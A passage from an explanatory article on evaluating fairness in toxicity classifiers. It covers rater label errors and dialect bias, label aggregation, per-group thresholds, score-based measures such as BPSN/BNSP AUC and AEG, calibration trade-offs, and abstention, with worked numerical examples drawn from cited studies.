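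Their approach can also test a particular result. In the earlier three-group example, the classifier caught 28 of the 40 toxic comments about group B, a TPR of 0.70, compared with 0.80 for group A. Overlooked abuse could explain the gap only if raters had missed at least 20 toxic comments about B and the classifier had caught all of them. That is hard to believe, since raters found only 40. But the gap also disappears if just 5 of the 12 comments the classifier missed were harmless and mislabeled as toxic, because 28 out of 35 is 0.80.

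Evaluators with little time should therefore start by rereading the comments that raters labelled toxic but the classifier didn't flag. In this section's first example, 36 of the 68 such comments about group B are harmless. Evaluators should also reread a sample of the flagged comments, because correcting only the classifier's apparent mistakes can make it look better but not worse.

### Flipping labels at random

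Adebayo and colleagues studied label errors by introducing them into five datasets, including Civil Comments, which has 1.8 million texts and for which they used sex as the group. They treated the existing labels as correct. In one experiment, they kept the model fixed and randomly flipped up to 30% of the test labels. In another, they flipped training labels, trained new models and tested them on unchanged data.

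Their main results concern calibration, the agreement between a model's scores and the actual share of positive cases. They also measured false positive and false negative rates, but calculated them from average scores, without a threshold. They looked at each group separately, so none of the results is a DEO.

In every dataset, calibration error changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest. For one income task, flipping 10% of the test labels changed a group's calibration error by at least 20%. In the training experiment, flipping just 5% of the labels clearly affected small groups. In a test on modified images, three training methods designed to withstand wrong labels protected the larger group as long as fewer than about 25% of the labels were wrong, but calibration for the smaller group suffered even when few labels were wrong.

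It is unclear how far this carries over to the DEO. Randomly flipping the same percentage of labels in a small group and a large one should, on average, distort their TPRs equally if they have the same base rate, though the small group's result will vary more by chance. The base rate matters far more than group size. If 10% of comments are toxic, flipping 10% of all labels leaves 90 of every 1,000 comments correctly labeled toxic and another 90 wrongly labeled toxic. A classifier with a true TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 then has a measured TPR of 0.45. In a group where half the comments are toxic, the same flip rate gives a measured TPR of 0.73.

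Real raters probably don't make errors like these, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge. Few people would label one in ten obviously friendly comments as toxic. Raters' mistakes cluster in particular kinds of text, and classifiers can learn those patterns.

The paper's method for finding wrong training labels may be more useful in practice. It estimates how much each label affects a group's calibration and ranks the training examples by that estimate. Among the top 50 examples, it found 10% to 40% more of the flipped labels than the alternatives did.

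### When raters misjudge a dialect

The best-known evidence of systematic errors concerns African-American English. In an example from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

In two collections of tweets, crowdworkers' labels correlated with the probability, estimated by a dialect detector, that a tweet was in African-American English. In the first collection, of 24,783 tweets, the correlation was 0.42 for the label "offensive" and −0.41 for the label for harmless tweets. In the second, of 99,996 tweets, it was 0.35 for "abusive". The correlation with "hate speech" in the first collection was close to zero (−0.06), so the link was with rude language in general.

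Correlations like these don't prove that the labels are wrong, because the first set came from a search for terms on a hate-speech list, which may have brought in different kinds of tweets from each dialect. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects, and say that checking this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms.

They then trained a classifier on each collection. The table shows how often the classifiers wrongly put tweets in a category, according to the raters' labels.

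| Training data | Wrongly classified as | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 24,783 tweets | Neither offensive nor hateful | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 99,996 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 99,996 tweets | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Sap and colleagues describe the unequal false positive rates as a violation of equality of opportunity. The second row also gives the TPR gap. Among tweets that raters had labelled offensive or hateful, the classifier missed 1.1% of those in African-American English and 7.9% of the rest, so its TPRs were 98.9% and 92.1%, a DEO of 6.8 points. The group labels describe the tweets' authors, so the higher TPR is not an advantage for the African-American English group.

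The classifiers behaved similarly on new tweets. On a large collection sorted by dialect, they gave tweets in African-American English more than twice the probability of being offensive or abusive. Sap and colleagues also used 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had stated their race, which avoids the uncertainty of a dialect detector. On these tweets, the first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. Davidson and colleagues had found the same pattern with classifiers trained on five collections.

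If a classifier makes the same mistakes as the raters, the assumption behind the first formula fails, and the problem can be hidden completely. Suppose 160 of 1,000 tweets in a dialect are toxic, and raters wrongly label another 40 toxic because of how they are written. A classifier trained on such labels flags 80% of the toxic tweets, 80% of the mislabeled ones and 5% of the remaining 800. Measured against the raters' labels, its TPR is 0.80 and its FPR is 5%. If it has the same rates for the other dialect, it looks perfectly fair. But it has flagged 72 of the 840 harmless tweets, a true FPR of 8.6%. The 46.3% in the table may be too low for the same reason.

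### Telling raters about the dialect

Sap and colleagues tested whether raters would judge tweets differently if they knew the dialect. They selected 1,351 tweets and asked crowdworkers whether each was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One set of workers saw only the tweet. A second set also saw its likely dialect, with instructions to treat this as a sign of the author's race. A third set had to consider the author's likely race directly. Each tweet got five ratings from each set of workers.

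The table shows the answers for tweets in African-American English.

| What workers knew | "Yes", offensive to anyone | "Yes", offensive to me |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

With "maybe" counted as half a yes, the average for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either kind of information. For "offensive to me", only the information about race lowered the average significantly, from 0.33 to 0.25.

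We can roughly estimate r from these results. If the workers who knew the dialect were right, and everything they called offensive also seemed offensive to the workers who didn't know it, then 33.1/42.5, or 78%, of the original "yes" labels were right. That is close to the 80% used for group B above, which was enough to create a gap of more than 10 points.

The change in the answers is good evidence that the usual practice of labelling without information about the author affects the result, but weaker evidence that the second set of answers is correct. Sap and colleagues note that 75% of the workers described themselves as white, and that people may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

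### Majority votes

Some comments may have no correct label. Pairs of workers in this experiment agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone, and many workers said a tweet could offend others even though it didn't offend them. Most datasets settle such disagreements by majority vote, which works well if the raters' errors are independent and equally likely for every group, but can make the labels less accurate if the raters share a bias.

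Suppose each rater has a 40% chance of calling a borderline comment toxic if it's in one dialect and a 60% chance if it's in another. With a single rater, the difference is 20 points. With five raters, the chances of a toxic majority are 32% and 68%, and with fifteen they are 21% and 79%, which nearly triples the difference. If the individual chances are 10% and 20%, however, five raters reduce the difference from 10 points to 5. Majority votes therefore reduce a bias on comments that most raters find harmless, and amplify it on comments where the bias determines which label most raters choose.

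*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a general upper limit for this effect, which grows with the square root of the number of raters if they all share the same bias. The paper also proves that the gap in the combined labels approaches the gap in the true labels as the crowd grows, if enough raters are reliable. If the reliable raters are right at least 80% of the time and the others may always be wrong, more than 62.5% of the crowd must be reliable. In one of the paper's simulations, majority voting amplified the bias when there were fewer than 15 raters. Toxicity datasets usually have fewer than that per comment, and the median in the paper's sample of Jigsaw comments was four.

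Estimating how reliable each rater is can make the labels more accurate but less fair. *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh, 2023) compares majority voting with two methods that do this. On 14,000 Jigsaw comments, majority voting had an accuracy of 92% and an equalized odds difference of 0.016, while the other two methods had accuracies of 93% and 95% and differences of 0.051 and 0.060.

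Removing biased raters doesn't work well either. Lazier and colleagues found that raters can be accurate overall and still treat groups unequally. Dropping these raters lowered the accuracy of the combined labels and left some comments with no raters at all. Lazier and colleagues probably overestimate how many raters are biased, because a rater who has judged only a few comments about a group will often show a large gap by chance.

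Singer and colleagues correct the combined labels instead. Their method, FairCrowd, estimates the probability that each comment is toxic from its ratings, then raises the threshold for one group and lowers it for the other until the shares labelled toxic differ by no more than a chosen amount. They tested it on the Jigsaw comments, grouped by whether they mention a discriminated group, and on the Berkeley hate-speech data. FairCrowd's labels were more accurate on the Jigsaw comments than those of an existing method that also corrects combined labels, especially when the permitted gap was small. The two methods were closer in accuracy on the Berkeley data.

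FairCrowd uses demographic parity because that criterion needs no true labels. This is risky for a test set. In Civil Comments, raters labelled comments mentioning homosexual people toxic about twice as often as those mentioning women. If the difference is real and the method brings the first rate down to the second, about half of the toxic labels in the first group disappear. The most disputed labels would be removed first, leaving mainly blatant abuse, which classifiers catch easily. The group's measured TPR would rise even though the classifier hadn't changed. FairCrowd makes more sense where there is good reason to think the base rates are equal and the raters are biased.

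### Should the targeted group decide?

Another response to disagreement is to give more weight to raters from the group a comment attacks. They may recognise coded insults that others miss, and they bear the harm if a moderator gets it wrong. There is also evidence against relying on other raters. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) cites a finding that raters with negative beliefs about a group are less likely to label speech against it as hateful.

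The choice of whose labels to use can change the DEO a great deal. Suppose raters in general label 80 comments about group B toxic, and a classifier flags 64 of them, so its TPR is 0.80, the same as for group A. Members of group B label the same 80 comments toxic, plus 20 more, mostly insinuations, and the classifier flags 4 of those 20. Under their labels, the TPR for group B is 0.68, 12 points below group A's.

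Gupta and colleagues built a classifier that predicts how raters from a given group would judge a comment about a given group. It is trained on individual ratings, and its inputs are the text, the rater's race and the race of the people targeted. One part of the model processes the text for all groups. The model then adds the outputs of small components, one for each rater group and one for each targeted group. With four groups of each kind, it needs eight of these components, whereas a separate one for every pairing would take sixteen, some with very little data.

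The final decision is a weighted average of the predictions for each group of raters. An operator sets the weights and can change them without retraining the model. In the experiments, raters from the group that the comment targeted had all the weight, so for a comment about Asian people the model predicted the judgement of Asian raters.

The test used the four largest racial groups in the Berkeley data and compared the method with two earlier approaches. One adds the rater's group to the text as extra words, and the other models the targeted group but not the rater. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) for each targeted group, and the last column gives the largest TPR gap when software, rather than human labels, identified the target.

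| Model | Asian | Black | Latinx | White | Largest gap | With detected targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Rater's group added to the text | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Targeted group only | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The gap shrank because the new model caught more abuse against every group and improved most for the group the old model had served worst. A larger share of its flags was also correct, so the improvement didn't come just from flagging more comments. It still missed almost half of the abuse against Asian people. Gupta and colleagues included no fairness target in training, and warn that better modelling won't always reduce gaps.

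The model in the table learned from every individual rating. A version that first combined the ratings within each racial group had the same gap of 0.17 and an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.64 instead of 0.65. Preserving the disagreement within groups therefore made little difference here. It still matters for interpreting the weights, because Asian raters disagree among themselves, and a prediction of "the Asian view" can hide that.

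Gupta and colleagues warn that an operator could use such weights to favour a privileged group's view, and they call for openness about which weights are in use. They also note that a rater's demographic group can be sensitive information. Their model doesn't need individual profiles, but it still requires raters to disclose their group.

The weighting also requires knowing whom a comment targets, which is often difficult, and having enough raters from that group. Gupta and colleagues left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander people because some combinations of rater and target were too rare. The method is meant to give targeted groups a say in the labels, but it would thus do least for the groups with the fewest raters. If each group's members define what counts as abuse against it, the TPRs compared in a DEO rely on labels from different panels, so part of a gap may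 reflect differences in how strict the panels are.

Weighting by target also doesn't help with tweets in African-American English that attack nobody. People who share the dialect of the tweet's author are best placed to judge those. Gupta and colleagues suggest adding the author's group to the model as a third factor, but they haven't tested this.

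## The decision threshold and measures based on scores

An equal opportunity difference describes a classifier at one threshold. Even with correct labels and a large sample, one group can have the higher TPR at a threshold of 0.5 and the other group at 0.8, using the same scores. Suppose a classifier gives these scores to ten toxic comments about each of two groups, G and H.

| Group | Scores of its ten toxic comments |
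|---|---|
| G | 0.96, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.76, 0.57, 0.44, 0.32, 0.21 |
| H | 0.87, 0.83, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74, 0.72, 0.68, 0.63, 0.58, 0.36 |

Counting the scores above each threshold gives the TPRs.

| Threshold | TPR of G | TPR of H | DEO (H minus G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |

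The sign changes because G's scores are more spread out than H's. Half of the abuse against G scores above 0.8, perhaps because it contains slurs, and much of the rest scores very low. Nearly all the abuse against H scores in the middle. An evaluator who chose a threshold of 0.7 would find no gap.

A site can also use two thresholds, deleting comments that score above 0.9 and sending those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a moderator. It would then delete three of the ten toxic comments about G and none of those about H, but take no action on three about G and one about H. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech AI, warns that conclusions about fairness in that field can also reverse when the threshold shifts.

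### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues propose leaving the classifier unchanged and giving each group its own threshold. In the example, thresholds of 0.4 for G and 0.6 for H catch eight of the ten toxic comments about each group, so the DEO is zero. Thresholds of 0.80 for G and 0.73 for H also give a DEO of zero, catching five toxic comments about each group. The operator can choose among such pairs by assigning a weight to each kind of error and picking the pair with the lowest weighted total. The lower threshold of 0.4 for G will flag more harmless comments about G, an error that equal opportunity does not measure. One fixed threshold per group is often not enough to satisfy equalized odds.

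"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" compares ways of setting the decision threshold, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 that cover four racial groups. With the same threshold for everyone, a lender would earn 99.3% of the highest possible profit. Requiring equal opportunity lowers this to 92.8%, equalized odds to 80.2% and demographic parity to 69.8%.

The operator can set the thresholds using only summary statistics for each group, but the software needs the group label of every new comment to apply them. Moderation systems often lack this label, and software that guesses it makes the errors described earlier. A comment about both G and H would also fall under two thresholds. If the software used the higher one, people attacking G could avoid being flagged by mentioning H.

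*Your fairness may vary* applies the method to toxicity classifiers built on more than a dozen language models. The groups are comments that mention a topic such as religion and comments that don't, and the datasets supply the labels. The method effectively enforced equalized odds, but it doesn't let the developer choose a smaller improvement to lose less accuracy. A newer method, Fair Score Transformer, lets the developer set how large a gap to allow. In the comparison by religion, it halved the equalized odds gap and lowered accuracy by only 2%.

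Some correction methods don't need the group label at decision time. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) describes one that works with or without the label, though the result is usually fairer with it. The corrected scores are fair only at the threshold the developer planned to use, so an operator who later changes the threshold has to repeat the correction.

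### Measures that use the whole range of scores

Borkan and colleagues wanted measures that don't depend on a threshold, partly because sites also use scores in other ways, such as sorting comments for review. Three of their measures use the AUC, which is the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates toxic from harmless comments perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The three measures differ in which sets of comments the toxic and harmless comments are drawn from.

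| Measure | Toxic comment from | Harmless comment from | Likely problem if the value is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | The classifier can't tell toxic from harmless within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | The background set | The group | False positives in the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | The group | The background set | Missed toxic comments in the group |

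The BNSP AUC concerns the same error as the DEO, but it compares the group's toxic comments with harmless comments from the background set. The DEO compares them with toxic ones. A closer relative of the DEO is the positive average equality gap (AEG):

Positive AEG = Pr(a toxic comment from the group outscores a toxic comment from the background set) − 1/2

The positive AEG ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and equals the DEO averaged over thresholds, with most weight on thresholds near the scores of many of the group's toxic comments. If G is the background set in the example, H's comment has the higher score in 43 of the 100 possible pairs, so the positive AEG is −0.07. This gap looks small even though the DEO reaches −0.30, because positive and negative gaps at different thresholds partly cancel out.

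The negative AEG is the same calculation for harmless comments, so it averages the gap in FPRs. Borkan and colleagues also define the positive AEG as an area between two curves, but that definition gives the opposite sign. The signs here follow their results, where a positive value means the group's comments score higher.

They tested the measures on simulated scores in which a group differed from the background set in a known way.

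| How the group differs | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores slightly higher | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Scores much higher | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Scores much lower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Toxic and harmless scores closer together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| Scores more spread out, without overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
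| Scores more spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

The subgroup AUC doesn't detect any shift in a group's scores, because a shift doesn't change the order of comments within the group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives an example from American courts, where a risk score had an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants.

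The BPSN AUC does not detect a downward shift and the BNSP AUC does not detect an upward one, so an evaluator needs both. The AEGs detect shifts in both directions, but their values change little between a slight shift and a large one. With the slight shift, a well-chosen threshold still separates toxic from harmless comments almost perfectly in both groups, so the DEO can be close to zero while the positive AEG is 0.42.

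None of the five measures detects when a group's scores are more spread out than the background set's, as long as toxic and harmless scores don't overlap, yet this difference can produce a large DEO. Suppose toxic comments score 0.80 on average in both sets, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in the group and 0.03 in the background. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.7 catches nearly all the toxic background comments but only 84% of the group's. The DEO is 16 points, but if harmless comments all score low, every measure in the table looks perfect.

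A seventh simulation repeated the large upward shift with a higher share of toxic comments in the group. All five values stayed the same, unlike accuracy and the share of texts flagged.

### What the measures found in Perspective

Borkan and colleagues compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth. Jigsaw had added harmless examples containing identity terms to the sixth model's training data. The table gives results for four terms on the 77,000 artificial sentences from Dixon and colleagues.

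| Term | BPSN AUC, first model | BPSN AUC, sixth model | Negative AEG, first model | Negative AEG, sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

The first model scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" above a toxic background sentence more often than not, while the sixth model rarely did. But the sixth model's negative AEGs are still close to the maximum of 0.5, so it scored harmless sentences with these terms higher than almost all other harmless sentences. At a low threshold, many harmless sentences with these terms could still be false positives.

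On real comments, the sixth model was better for most identities in comments of fewer than 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most examples, but little changed over comments of all lengths. Negative AEGs were mostly positive, meaning that non-toxic comments that mentioned an identity tended to score higher than other non-toxic comments. Positive AEGs were mostly negative. Toxic comments that mentioned an identity tended to score lower than other toxic comments, so averaged over thresholds, the models missed more of them. Borkan and colleagues take this pattern as part of a general tendency to treat comments about identity as toxic, although the positive AEGs show the opposite for toxic comments.

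All five measures still need group labels and reliable toxicity labels. If raters wrongly call harmless comments about a group toxic, and the classifier scores them low, the group's subgroup AUC, BNSP AUC and positive AEG all fall.

Measures based on scores also require a system that outputs scores, and not every moderation system does. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a test of commercial moderation services, could report AUCs alongside TPRs and FPRs for each target group. But *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) notes that guard models, which are language models trained to screen text, don't directly output the probability of each class. An evaluator can often use the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe" instead.

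*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) used such probabilities for most of the language models it tested as moderators. OpenAI hides them for gpt-5.4-mini, so Hu had to leave that model's score-based results blank. The alternative is to ask a model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. For every model Hu ranked, these ratings were better calibrated than the probabilities, but many comments have the same score because there are only ten possible values.

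### Calibration by group

A classifier is calibrated by group if a score means the same thing in every group. Of the comments about Muslims that score 0.7, 70% should be toxic, and likewise for every other group and score:

Pr(toxic | score = r, group = g) = r

Similar calibration across groups matters most when people read the scores. If 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity for one group and 40% for another, a moderator has a reason to treat the same score differently by group. But calibration isn't enough. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, point out that a model that gives every case its group's base rate is perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. They recommend checking that both calibration and a measure such as the AUC are similar across groups.

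The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts comments into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of toxic comments there, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size. In small groups, the two figures differ by chance in every bin, so the ECE comes out too high even if the model is perfectly calibrated. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) describes a model that seemed better calibrated for people with light skin than for people with dark skin, but the difference came from the sizes of the two groups. Petersen and colleagues propose a corrected measure that reduces the bias caused by small group sizes.

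### The conflict with equal error rates

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier is perfect. The score must be calibrated within each group, toxic comments must have the same average score in every group, and so must harmless comments.

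The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let μ be a group's base rate, a the average score of its toxic comments and b the average score of its harmless ones. If the scores are calibrated, their overall average equals the base rate:

μ = μa + (1 − μ)b

Rearranging gives

(1 − a) / b = (1 − μ) / μ

If two groups have the same a and b, the left side is the same for both, so their base rates must be equal unless the classifier is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). For example, if toxic comments score 0.60 on average in both groups, harmless comments must average 0.04 in a group with a base rate of 10% and 0.17 in one with a base rate of 30%.

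A similar conflict arises once a threshold turns scores into decisions. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, relates the error rates to precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive:

FPR = μ / (1 − μ) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

In Civil Comments, 13.7% of comments about women and 28.4% of those about homosexual people are toxic. A classifier with a TPR and a precision of 0.80 for both groups would therefore have FPRs of 3.2% and 7.9%. The DEO would be zero, but equalized odds would not hold because the FPRs would differ by almost five points. Chouldechova used the formula to explain results from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Its precision was similar for Black and white defendants at most cut-offs, but 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended, so the error rates had to differ.

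Equal opportunity constrains only one error rate, so it can hold together with calibration. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) prove this in *On Fairness and Calibration* for error rates computed from average scores. Suppose toxic comments average 0.70 in one group and 0.60 in another, and the classifier can't be improved for the second. The developer then has to make it worse for the first, by replacing the scores of randomly chosen comments with that group's base rate, the share of its comments that are toxic. If the base rate is 10%, one in six of the group's comments would score 0.10 regardless of content, including some threats. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to this, and suggest choosing either calibration or equal error rates.

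Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that a classifier can sometimes have both calibrated scores and decisions with equal error rates. The impossibility proofs do not rule this out because they apply both conditions to the same output. On COMPAS, the paper's method removed the gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. It works only if the precision in each group is at least equal to the threshold and the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative is more than one minus the threshold.

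The precision condition is hard to meet for toxicity because toxic comments are rare. With a TPR of 0.80, an FPR of 0.05 and a base rate of 10%, only 64% of flagged comments are toxic, which is below a threshold of 0.7. Precision also differs between the groups, so a flag would be more reliable for one group than another.

### Three training methods on Civil Comments

Surana examined ranking and calibration together by training DistilBERT, a small language model, in three ways on 160,000 texts from Civil Comments. Ordinary training minimises the average error. Reweighting gives more weight to comments from rare combinations of identity and toxicity label. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps raising the weight of the combinations on which the model currently performs worst.

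Of the 20,000 comments in the test set, 18,217 mentioned no identity and served as the background set. The table gives the BPSN AUC for the eight groups.

| Group | Comments | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 566 | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.892 |
| Male | 506 | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.885 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.938 |
| White | 276 | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
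| Black | 146 | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.850 | 0.928 | 0.883 |

Both fairness methods raised the BPSN AUC for every group but lowered the BNSP AUC wherever Surana could measure it. With reweighting, for example, the BNSP AUC for comments about white people fell from 0.948 to 0.830, which means that toxic comments about them more often scored below harmless background comments. Surana could not measure the BNSP AUC for Black, Muslim, Jewish or gay people, for whom missed abuse is perhaps the greatest concern, because the test set had fewer than 50 toxic comments about each group.

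A better BPSN AUC also didn't mean fewer false positives at every threshold. Compared with ordinary training, reweighting raised the share of harmless comments about white people that scored above 0.9 from 0.5% to 10.4%, even though it lowered their average score from 0.214 to 0.129. One of these comments compared how often police shoot white and Black people, and its score rose from 0.68 to 0.99. Some of these apparent false positives may be the raters' mistakes, since another comment labeled harmless in this group called people "Nazi scum".

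The next table shows how much higher the ECE was for each group than for the background set, with 95% intervals.

| Group | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.029 (0.026 to 0.060) | 0.069 (0.047 to 0.094) | 0.007 (−0.009 to 0.037) |
| Male | 0.033 (0.030 to 0.066) | 0.085 (0.060 to 0.115) | 0.010 (−0.008 to 0.045) |
| Christian | 0.032 (0.025 to 0.060) | 0.049 (0.027 to 0.075) | −0.008 (−0.021 to 0.018) |
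| White | 0.077 (0.064 to 0.144) | 0.232 (0.182 to 0.288) | 0.017 (−0.012 to 0.078) |
| Muslim | 0.061 (0.053 to 0.111) | 0.092 (0.058 to 0.133) | −0.014 (−0.038 to 0.037) |
| Black | 0.085 (0.077 to 0.180) | 0.230 (0.168 to 0.306) | 0.027 (−0.006 to 0.104) |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.087 (0.075 to 0.166) | 0.153 (0.088 to 0.221) | −0.004 (−0.035 to 0.080) |
| Jewish | 0.134 (0.096 to 0.205) | 0.160 (0.082 to 0.243) | 0.011 (−0.024 to 0.122) |

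Surana concludes that ordinary training treats every group unfairly, which the overall ECE of 0.013 does not show. Reweighting widened the gaps. Group DRO closed them only by making calibration poor everywhere, with an ECE of 0.118 on the background set.

I don't think the gaps for ordinary training are as certain as the intervals suggest, because ECE is overestimated in small groups and Surana didn't correct for this. Suppose 50 of the 83 comments about Jewish people score close to zero and the other 33 are spread evenly over the remaining 14 bins. Even a perfectly calibrated model would then have an average ECE of about 0.10, compared with the reported 0.144. Most of the estimates for ordinary training also lie near the bottom of their intervals, as happens when the bootstrap adds chance variation a second time. The increase for white and Black people after reweighting is more convincing,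 because it was measured on the same comments and is far larger.

Temperature scaling, a common fix for poor calibration, makes all of a model's scores more or less extreme by the same factor. It reduced the calibration error of Hu's general-purpose models to between a third and a sixth of its original size without changing any decision, but it did not improve the calibration of Surana's three models. Because it applies a single factor to every score, it also can't fix errors that differ between groups.

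### Group thresholds and abstention in practice

Surana also tried a separate threshold for each group on the model with ordinary training, choosing the one that brought the group's error rate closest to the background set's on a validation set (data kept aside for such choices). Surana tried abstention as well, in which the classifier decides only the comments with the most extreme scores and leaves the rest to a human moderator. The table gives each group's error rate minus the background set's.

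| Group | One threshold (0.5) | Own threshold | Abstaining on 30% of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.199 | 0.197 | 0.114 |
| Muslim | 0.093 | 0.112 | 0.037 |
| Male | 0.051 | 0.047 | −0.003 |
| Female | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.001 |

Separate thresholds barely helped, and two of the four gaps grew. Surana attributes this to some harmless comments having such high scores that no threshold separates them from toxic ones. Choosing thresholds from a few hundred validation comments per group probably also limited the improvement. The result doesn't test Hardt and colleagues' correction, because the error rate here combines missed abuse and false positives. Separate thresholds can nearly always equalise the TPRs, but they can't make a classifier equally accurate for a group in which it confuses toxic and harmless comments.

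Abstention worked much better on average. Leaving 30% of comments to humans cut the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. But about 12% of the remaining decisions on comments about white people were still wrong. Many of these mistakes had extreme scores, so the classifier didn't refer them to humans.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found the same pattern in five datasets. For Civil Comments, they grouped comments by toxicity label and by whether the comment mentioned Christianity. As the model abstained more, accuracy on the worst-performing of these four groups sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. The model was less accurate on that group than a hypothetical model that abstained equally across groups, because the group had a disproportionate share of the confident mistakes.

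*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that uncertain predictions are concentrated in under-represented groups. If a moderated site sent uncertain predictions to human reviewers, comments about those groups would wait for review more often.

The two studies disagree about Group DRO. Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy for every group after training with this method, whereas in Surana's test the error rate rose as the model abstained more. The cause may be Surana's version of the method, which ended up giving 83% of the weight to comments that mention no identity (91% of the test set), so training still concentrated on those comments. Surana also used only one small model, whose AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564 on a second dataset, HateXplain, so these results may not apply to other models or sites.

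Abstention also makes the DEO ambiguous. Suppose a classifier flags 70 of a group's 100 toxic comments, misses 10 and leaves 20 to moderators. The TPR is 0.70 if only the classifier's flags count, 0.875 if the evaluator excludes the 20 comments left to moderators, and 0.90 if the moderators flag all 20. Two groups can have equal TPRs under one calculation and unequal TPRs under another, so an evaluator should report how many toxic comments the classifier left to moderators in each group.

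## Measures that need no demographic labels

A gap between groups can have more than one cause. Hardt and colleagues proved that an evaluator who has only the decisions, the toxicity labels and the group labels can't always tell which. An evaluator can get around this by changing the identity terms in a text and checking whether the score changes. This requires a list of identity terms but no group label for each text. Other measures use no identity information.

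### Two causes with the same numbers

Hardt and colleagues compare two situations in their proof. In a toxicity version, half of a site's comments mention group A and half mention group B. In the first situation, the classifier scores the hostility of the wording, then adds 1 if the comment mentions A and subtracts 1 if it mentions B, because comments about A are more often toxic. In the second, the classifier scores only the content, not the identity words, and comments about A have more of the content that makes a comment toxic.

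For some choices of parameters, the scores, labels and groups have exactly the same distribution in both situations. In Hardt and colleagues' construction, about 88% of cases are positive in one group and 12% in the other, and the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Comments | Average score | Flagged at a threshold of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, about A | 2 | 97.7% |
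| Toxic, about B | 0 | 50% |
| Harmless, about A | 0 | 50% |
| Harmless, about B | −2 | 2.3% |

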